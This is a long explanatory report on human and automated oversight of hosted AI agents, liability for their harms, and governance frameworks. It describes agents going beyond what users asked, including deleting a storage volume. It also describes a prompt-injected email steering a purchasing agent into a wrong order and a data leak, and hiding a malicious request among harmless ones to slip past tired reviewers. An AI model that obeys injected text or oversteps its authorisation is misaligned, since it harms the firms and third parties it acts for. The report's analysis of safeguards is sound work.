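The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have a model review actions instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user if that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead. For purchases, the safe choice is to let an unanswered request expire.

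### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

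Anthropic measured reviewers' accuracy more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding task in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

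The testers had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when announcing that automated review would become the default on several of its plans. Low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who are closer to the small firm's employees. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action for approval, another relied on automated review, and the third set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

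The group with rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the seven excessive actions. Its blocking rate was 20 percentage points below that of people asked to approve every action and about 15 points below that of automated review. The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Once Yan counted the time spent writing rules, the group didn't reliably save time either.

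Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve every action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The requests in Yan's study described everyday actions in ordinary language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. Excessive actions also made up more than a third of Yan's simulated day, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many routine ones. A real purchasing agent would probably produce few bad requests, so the lower figure is a more realistic warning of how routine weakens human review.

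*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, one agent asked for permission to run a script with a routine name but did not show what the script would do.

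#### How habits change with experience

People also change how they supervise an agent as they become familiar with it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favorably, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

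Anthropic argues on this basis that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It wants them to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The accuracy results support the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to apply to the purchasing agent, because the data come from interactive sessions, and a user who is asleep when the agent places an order cannot interrupt it.

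Automated review works at any hour, but it can misjudge what a user has authorised. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases of Claude Code going too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had already agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change did not authorise overwriting the project's history. An automated reviewer at the firm could make the same error by treating one approved purchase from a new supplier as permission for the next. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

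### The reviewer's workload

If the firm opened more offices, raised its spending limits and used one purchasing agent for all the offices, the agent might ask the office manager to approve 120 orders a day. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take her 40 minutes, plus the time she loses switching between them and her other work.

Say that 84 of these orders cost 50 dollars or less, 24 cost more than 50 and up to 200, and 12 cost more than 200. The firm could ask her only about orders above a threshold:

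| The agent asks about | Requests a day | Time at 20 seconds each | Most it could spend without review in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 120 | 40 minutes | Nothing |
| Orders above 50 dollars | 36 | 12 minutes | 4,200 dollars |
| Orders above 200 dollars | 12 | 4 minutes | 9,000 dollars |

With the 200-dollar threshold, she could spend three minutes on each request and still finish sooner than before. But up to 9,000 dollars of orders would go unreviewed, unless a Gatekeeper also capped the day's total.

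Whether fewer requests make the firm safer depends on how quickly reviewers tire and on where the bad orders are. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity), but never below 0.2

If the office manager's capacity is 25, her reliability reaches the minimum at the 65th request. Across all 120 requests, she would catch about half of the bad orders on average. If the agent asked only about the 36 orders above 50 dollars, she would catch more than 95% of the bad orders in that group and none of the bad orders below the threshold. The threshold therefore helps only if more than about half of the bad orders cost over 50 dollars.

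In Turan's own simulation, which used 125 actions by coding agents and the same capacity, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked the reviewer about every action. When it asked about only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. When the system asked about most routine actions, a malicious request hidden behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. However, Turan chose the formula's numbers rather than measuring them in people, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. The model therefore supports the general point that each request leaves reviewers less attention for the others, but it doesn't support any particular threshold.

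Price is also a poor measure of some risks. An agent can reveal a confidential quote or change a supplier's bank details without spending anything. The firm should require human approval for such actions whatever the amount, and let small orders from approved suppliers go through without it.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. On Friday the office manager approves a 450-dollar payment to the paper supplier for the agent to send on Monday. Over the weekend a fraudulent email causes the agent to replace the supplier's account number in its memory. If the approval recorded only "pay the paper supplier 450 dollars", Monday's payment to the fraudster would appear to match it.

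Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a much faster version, in which a malicious web page shows the correct recipient while the user reads the request, then substitutes another as the browser submits the form. The paper's remedy, execution binding, records the recipient and the amount when the user approves the request. Just before the request leaves the browser, the software compares it with that record. If anything differs, the software stops the request and asks the user again.

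The record would have to include the account number to protect Monday's payment. The comparison should also happen outside the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval and carries out only the operation that matches it.

Binding can't help when the approved terms are themselves out of date. If the supplier really closed its old account on Saturday, a payment exactly as approved would go to the wrong place. Before sending the money, the payment service should therefore also check the following:

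- The account number is still the one in the firm's own register.
- The invoice is still unpaid.
- Nobody has withdrawn the approval or the permission behind it.
- Enough of the month's budget remains.

One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* (2025) is to have a model rewrite the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. This is easy to add, but a misled agent could rely on its own memory and confirm a false number.

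Giving each approval an expiry time limits how far conditions can change before the agent acts. *Approved Too Late* (2026) observes that related research on checking actions in advance doesn't estimate how long an approval stays valid, so the firm has to choose the expiry time itself. It could let approval for an order expire with the supplier's quote, and approval for a payment expire at the end of the next working day.

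Exact terms may also lead to more requests, because every small change would need a new approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the calls that carry out a single decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The manager could approve "up to 200 dollars of toner from this supplier, to this account, by Friday", and the agent could then reserve the stock, order it and pay without asking again. Software should check those limits, because a model that judges whether an earlier approval covers a new action may apply it too broadly, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did.

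### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

Standing permissions also become outdated, though more slowly. The firm's policy addresses this by expiring on 31 December, when even a forgotten agent loses its permissions.

The renewal date also gives a person a regular reason to review the agent as a whole. The manager could see what the agent bought, which permissions it never used and which requests she refused. Reviewing seven permissions every three months, at five minutes each, would take her 140 minutes a year, while approving 120 orders takes 40 minutes every working day.

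Short permission periods give better protection but cause more interruptions. If an agent's payment permission lapses during the manager's holiday, an invoice may go unpaid, and the firm may then be tempted to set a very long period or renew automatically. It could instead vary the period by risk, with three months for payments and a year for reading a price list, and send a warning two weeks before expiry. Unused permissions should lapse without a renewal request.

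Renewal could become as reflexive as any other approval, especially if the screen offers a single "renew all" button. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The manager's many earlier approvals are therefore weak evidence that she wants the permission to continue.

### The approver who takes the blame

The office manager approves her 118th request of the day, a 900-dollar payment that goes to a fraudster. The log records her name and the time. The firm, the host and the framework's developer can all cite her approval, although she had 20 seconds to decide and the request did not include the account number.

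Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it. On this view, adding an approver may make matters worse, because the firm can claim human oversight without changing anything else.

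One reply is that an approver of this kind would not meet the definition of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it may be unfair to hold people responsible if they lacked knowledge or a real opportunity to act. They trace responsibility back to the people who designed or prepared the system when an operator could not have done better. They also think designers must enable users to check whether the system lets them do their duty. In this case, much of the blame, though not necessarily legal liability, would move to whoever left the account number off the screen and sent one person 120 requests a day.

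Tracing can also lead back to the approver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. If the office manager had set the threshold herself and rejected a proposal to reduce the number of requests, she would be partly responsible for the workload.

Another reply is that removing the approver would remove some protection. In Yan's study, people stopped many excessive actions when the requests were clear and few. This supports keeping approval as a safeguard, but it doesn't justify blaming an approver who had to work under much worse conditions.

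The firm could test its approver by occasionally inserting a harmless request with an obvious fault, much as Anthropic's experimenters did, and counting how many she catches. It could also check whether she sees the exact terms, has time to look them up, can refuse without being reprimanded for delaying an order, and has the authority to change the rules. If she catches one test request in seven, the firm should redesign the process before relying on her approval, and it would have little basis for blaming her for missing a real fault.

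## Who is legally responsible for harm

The office manager may take the blame within the firm for a bad payment, but an outsider who has lost money wants to know whom to sue.

Suppose a line in an email misleads the purchasing agent into ordering $480 worth of toner for a printer the firm no longer owns. The agent also emails the firm's supplier list to a competitor of one of the suppliers. The list includes the prices each supplier quoted in confidence and the names of their sales staff. The toner seller wants to be paid. A paper merchant on the list loses a customer worth $6,000 a year and wants compensation.

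Whoever wrote the email is the most obvious defendant, but may be impossible to find. The table gives the likely position of everyone else under American law.

| Party | The toner order | The leaked list | How far courts have tested this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm (operator) | Probably has to pay | Liable if it broke a promise of confidentiality, and perhaps if it was careless | Well tested for simpler automated orders |
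| The employee (user) | Normally owes nothing | Normally owes nothing | Well tested for employees in general |
| The host | Owes the seller nothing without some fault of its own | The same | Untested for hosted agents |
| The model developer | The same | A negligence claim is possible but difficult | Early rulings about other kinds of harm |
| The tool provider | Liable to the firm if it ignored a limit it had agreed to enforce | The same, if it had agreed to block such emails | Ordinary contract law, untested for agents |

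In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) observed for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Most of this section therefore applies older rules to new facts.

### The firm and its employee

In American law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, so a program cannot be one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that many courts follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a human buyer had exceeded his authority by ordering the toner, the firm could argue that the seller had no reason to think he was allowed to place the order. That argument fits the purchasing agent's order less well, because the order is more like one the firm placed itself using a tool.

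The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, settles part of this question by allowing two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. So the firm probably owes the $480, unless the seller wrote the misleading text or knew the order was a mistake.

It can be hard to establish what a seller knew when the seller uses software to trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer of the seller's software had known when he wrote it, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. It stressed that these programs always produced the same output from the same input. A language model doesn't reliably do so, and nobody writes its pricing decisions in advance, so the court's test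 may not apply to it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a firm that denied responsibility for a toner order placed by its agent.

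If the firm had agreed to keep the paper merchant's prices confidential, the leak broke the contract, and the firm's care in setting up the agent would usually be no defence. Without such a promise, the merchant would have to prove negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The merchant could point out that the firm let an agent that reads strangers' emails also send confidential files, even though published experiments had shown how such agents go wrong.

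But the merchant has lost only money, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or other special relationship. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a leaking gas storage facility. The merchant could well lose for the same reason, even if the firm was careless.

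An employer is normally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, so the employee who asked for printer paper is unlikely to be held personally liable. But a consumer who subscribes to a shopping agent is the buyer and may have to pay for an unwanted order. The consumer can then claim against the company that runs the agent if its terms allow it.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

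Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The firm therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it had told the agent to buy only what employees requested and that the agent ordered the toner on its own. The section began as bill AB 316, which Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presented as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

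The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule is narrow. It removes a defence but creates no new duty, so the merchant would still have to prove a broken promise or negligence. The company being sued also keeps its other defences. It could show that the merchant's customer had decided to leave before the leak, that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that another company was partly to blame.

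Defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. This foreseeability defence may cause trouble, because a good lawyer can turn much of the first argument into the second. Courts will have to decide how much of the old defence survives this way. They will also have to decide whether a host "uses" an agent by running it for a customer. The wording covers the model developer and the firm much more clearly.

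### The companies behind the agent

To make any of the other companies pay, the merchant would need to show that the company was itself at fault. The merchant could argue that the model developer was careless to supply a model that obeyed an instruction in an email. The developer could reply that prompt injection is a known weakness and that the firm chose to give the model both the list and a way to send it. The host would be at fault only for something like a broken security barrier or a refusal to act after the firm had reported the problem. A payment company would have trouble defending itself if it had agreed to block orders above 200 dollars and let this one through.

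Two early American rulings suggest that courts won't automatically excuse the developers of AI software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue the maker of screening software as an agent of the employers who used it, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to the software's maker. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot after a teenager's death. Both rulings came before trial and only allowed the claims to continue. Neither helps much with a merchant's lost sales, because *Mobley* rested on discrimination law and *Garcia* concerned a death.

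#### What the contracts add

The firm has contracts with most of these companies, and the companies wrote them. Microsoft's disclaimer, described earlier, is one example of how they limit their responsibility. Amazon (2025) criticised similar terms in a letter to Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. Amazon, writing as Perplexity's opponent, said the terms let Perplexity collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming any responsibility for data security.

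Many service contracts also cap what the provider owes. If the firm had paid its host $300 in the past year, and the contract capped claims at a year's fees, the firm could recover at most $300 of the $6,480 at stake. It might recover nothing, because such contracts often exclude lost profits.

These terms don't bind the paper merchant, who never agreed to them, so the merchant can sue the host despite them. But if the firm's contract contains an indemnity, a promise to cover the host's losses from such claims, the host can recover those losses from the firm, which operates the agent.

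### When a website refuses the agent

A seller may object to an agent even when it orders what the user wanted. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, then sued in November 2025 (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

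In March 2026, a district judge in California sided with Amazon and temporarily barred the assistant. She found that it was acting without Amazon's authorisation even if the user had given it permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Stays from the appeals court kept the ban from taking effect.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express, in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, described it as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least 5,000 dollars of loss within a year. The court decided only the question of access, and reasoned roughly as follows:

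1. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
2. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The user's browser does.
3. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that gained access.
4. On these facts the user entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

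Smith added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve any ambiguity against liability, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the site objects, because it found that Perplexity had not "accessed" anything. An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), still favours websites on that point. Power had its users' consent to send messages through Facebook, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case without overruling it, noting that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it.

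The court relied partly on the way screen information passed through the user's device, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The hosted purchasing agent has no such device in between, because the host's machines contact the supplier's website directly. If the supplier had forbidden agents, it would have a stronger argument than Amazon had that someone other than the employee accessed its computers. That would most likely be the employee's firm, which holds the customer account and set up the agent. With a consumer service, it could be the company that runs the agent for its users. No court has decided this, and Smith expressly left open what would follow if Perplexity controlled its assistant more closely.

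Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

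This approach relies on contract, an option the August ruling had left open. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. A website's terms may therefore bind the customer even when the anti-hacking law does not apply to the software company, and a customer who breaks them risks losing the account.

On 1 December the district judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). At a hearing eleven days earlier, the judge had also indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Amazon may try to prove the claims that survive this stage, but it has not yet won on any of them.

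### Roles under the EU's AI Act

If the small firm were in the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 would also apply. It gives duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

The firm is clearly a deployer. It may also be the provider, because it assembled the agent from a framework, a model and several tools, and putting a system into use includes supplying it for one's own use. If the firm had bought a finished purchasing agent under a software company's brand, that company would be the provider. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model for companies that build on it. A host that only rents out computing does not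 fit the definition of provider or deployer well, but it would become a provider if it sold an agent under its own name. These are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of how much freedom it has. It qualifies if it is a safety component of a product such as machinery or a medical device, or if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or access to education. An agent that only buys toner meets neither condition.

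The purchasing agent could still become high-risk without anyone noticing, for example if employees start asking it to plan shifts and it assigns them using what it has stored about each person's habits. Allocating work by individual behaviour or personal traits is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. This is more likely to happen with a persistent agent because its work can grow one request at a time. The Act exempts minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human decision, but not if the system profiles people.

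These high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A firm whose agent planned shifts in 2026 would have no high-risk duties under the Act, though employment and data protection law would still apply.

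The AI Act also gives the paper merchant no right to compensation. Authorities enforce it mainly with fines. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Injured people therefore rely on national law and the EU's rules for defective products.

### Software as a defective product

The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

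The Directive settles a long-standing dispute by counting software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over a network. The company that developed a hosted agent can therefore be a manufacturer even if customers never install it. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model developer, can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

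For ordinary goods, a manufacturer's responsibility largely depends on the state of the product when it left the factory. Software changes afterwards, and the Directive deals with this in several ways:

- A manufacturer that keeps control of its software, for example by sending updates, remains liable for defects that an update introduces. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.
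- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. The Directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can behave unexpectedly should remain liable for the harm this causes.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

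The last rule is hard to apply to composable agents. An operator that replaces the model, adds its own tools and offers the result to customers may have taken over the manufacturer's responsibility. If the agent writes a defective tool for itself, the original developer could argue that the operator approved the tool, but an injured customer could reply that the developer sold software designed to write tools. The Directive supports the customer's argument, but courts have not yet applied it to an agent.

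A substantial modification also counts as a new release, so an agent that went into service in 2025 could come under the new rules if someone substantially changes it after 9 December 2026.

A court can also help claimants by ordering a company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can presume the same if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A contract cannot exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a clause like Microsoft's would be no defence.

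However, the Directive offers almost nothing for the June incident. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Lost profits and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Neither the toner seller nor the paper merchant has a claim, but an individual whose household agent deleted ten years of family photographs could.

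### Whether running an agent is still hosting

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is also not liable for illegal information that a customer stores with it if it doesn't know about the information, or acts quickly once it does. It loses this protection if the customer acts under its authority or control. The host has no general duty to monitor its customers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on the limits of an older version of this rule in cases about other services. In *Google France* (2010) and *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that the rule protects only companies in a neutral, technical role. A company cannot rely on the protection if it takes an active part that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it, for example by helping sellers promote their offers.

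Running an agent involves more than storage. If the agent has saved the leaked list in a public file, the host is storing that information for a customer, so it is probably protected until it learns of the file. It can lose that protection if the merchant reports the file with enough detail to make the illegality clear and the host does nothing.

The toner order fits the Act less well, because the seller is complaining about something the agent did, while the Act's wording covers storing "information provided by a recipient of the service". A host could reply that it is neutral because it runs every customer's code automatically and doesn't know who is buying toner. This argument weakens as the host supplies more of the agent. If Cloudflare's Agent Memory extracted a wrong account number from a conversation, for example, the customer would not have provided that number in any ordinary sense.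 A company that supplies the model, the framework and the machines would find it hardest to claim that it is only a host. These are arguments from the Act's text and from cases about marketplaces and search engines.

A host without this protection is not automatically liable, because the injured person still needs a ground for a claim under national law, such as negligence. The protection may not matter for the sales staff's names in the leaked list, because the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* (2025) that an online marketplace could not use its hosting protection to avoid its data protection duties.

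The best-known American protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would matter if an agent published a defamatory article, as in the matplotlib case. Whether text from a model counts as information from "someone else" is unsettled, especially if the host runs the model. Section 230 would probably be irrelevant to a claim for the price of toner, because that claim does not treat the host as a publisher.

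### Whether anyone is left to answer

Some philosophers think that cases like the June incident can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and users of machines that learn are increasingly unable to do this, so he concluded that it would be unjust to blame them and that there is nobody else to blame.

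Helen Nissenbaum described a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When a large group builds a system, each person's contribution may be too small or too innocent to attract blame. The June incident raises the same problem because each company involved can blame another. The firm gave the agent access to the list, a framework author wrote the loop, the model followed the instructions in the email, and a mail service delivered the result.

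Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, not all of which require the kind of control Matthias had in mind. We can ask the firm to explain itself, put things right or change its practices, even if nobody there deserves moral condemnation.

The law mostly supports Tigard's position on the operator. The firm owes the toner seller the price under the contract, so the seller doesn't need to find anyone who understood the model. A merchant with a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position. A claim doesn't fail because several parties were careless. In California, if a court finds that three companies' carelessness caused a financial loss the merchant can claim for, the merchant can collect the full 6,000 dollars from any one of them. That company then has to recover the others' shares.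 The EU's product directive has a similar rule.

Matthias's argument is stronger where liability depends on fault. If the firm had used sensible limits, the model developer had trained its model to resist such emails, and the attack was new, a merchant without a contract could sue only the attacker, because no one else had been careless. Legislators could close this gap by making operators liable regardless of fault. The European Parliament recommended this for high-risk AI in 2020, but the Commission's later proposal, since withdrawn, relied on fault.

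An operator who is liable under existing law may also be unable to pay. If the small firm has closed and its agent keeps running, the merchant may win a judgment against a company with no assets. The host and the model developer have the money, but the merchant would still have to show that one of them did something wrong.

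## Standards and rules proposed for hosted agents

A court judgment comes after the harm, and one against a firm that has closed would do little for the person harmed. Governments and researchers have proposed measures that might prevent such harm or make it easier to trace. Those written specifically for agents are mostly voluntary guidance or research proposals. Some binding rules, mainly in the EU, also apply to hosts, but legislators wrote them for ordinary websites and cloud services.

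### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) provides guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, which in the purchasing example means the firm.

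IMDA recommends that each agent have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central system should issue these identities and list them with their permissions, so that the organisation can find and remove agents it no longer needs. If someone regularly checks the list, this would help the firm find the purchasing agent after the person responsible for it has left.

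Permissions should be narrow, limited in time and no greater than those of the person who grants them. They should also be non-transferable by default, which makes it harder for an agent to work through sub-agents. The firm could issue the payment sub-agent its own permission, but a separate credential can allow more than the task requires. IMDA acknowledges that current systems have difficulty handling agents that start other agents or serve several people with different permissions.

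IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to prompt instructions. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not act.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might decide where approval is worthwhile. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security or live systems. Deleting PocketOS's storage volume would probably have belonged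 in that last group, but classifying it that way would have helped only if the agent had also lacked a token that allowed it.

IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw and similar agents unsupervised for long periods, and against using them in their default form in systems that handle financial transactions. A purchasing agent that orders toner unattended at two in the morning goes against both parts of this advice, although a firm with a well-built payment Gatekeeper could argue that the advice concerns software with weaker controls.

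Version 1.5 distinguishes platform providers from the companies that build agents on their platforms, but it relies mainly on customers to influence hosts. IMDA tells organisations to settle responsibilities in contracts and to ask for keys with narrow permissions, separate agent identities and logs of tool calls. If a provider doesn't offer these, the organisation should consider another provider or give the agent less to do. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, can act on this advice, and by default it confines agents bundled with other companies' software to that software. The small firm can change hosts but would struggle to negotiate Cloudflare's terms.

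Because the framework is voluntary, organisations mostly check their own compliance through tests, audits and logs that nobody can delete. For example, the consultancy Knovel tested a property developer's agent by logging in through seven accounts with different access rights. It asked indirect questions about information outside each account's permissions, then compared the answers with those from authorised accounts. The purchasing firm could run a similar test by logging in as the temporary worker and asking for a 400-dollar chair. IMDA's case studies describe useful methods, but most come from the companies concerned, and the studies do not measure how much harm the framework prevents.

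### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on technical standards for AI agents in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the agency hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards. NIST's recent documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order of September 2026.

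NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began a more specific project the same month. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked companies how they might identify agents and what information an identity should include. Galluzzo counts more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

The NCCoE team drew on those responses in NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August. The paper found that people often give agents their own passwords or long-lived keys. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that only one service will accept, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a stolen token useless without a matching secret key.

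The same article discusses Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for passing the details of a request along a chain of people and agents. If the payment service received such a token with the order for the 400-dollar chair, it could compare the amount with the temporary worker's own limit. NIST also warns that an agent can ask for a password through MCP's "elicitation" feature, which requests input from a person during a task.

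In October NIST set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Organisations should also separate an agent's permissions from its model's choice of actions, and keep a log that the agent cannot alter.

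These principles cover both companies' and consumers' agents, and organisations are meant to apply them according to risk. Biometric Update reports that NIST does not think existing standards and technology can fully meet all ten.

There is also no official test of compliance. A November version of NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments on a rolling basis. The centre plans demonstrations and a practice guide, which would give auditors and customers a working example to compare with a real system. The guidance could become binding on an operator if a customer wrote it into a contract.

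#### Incidents during training and use

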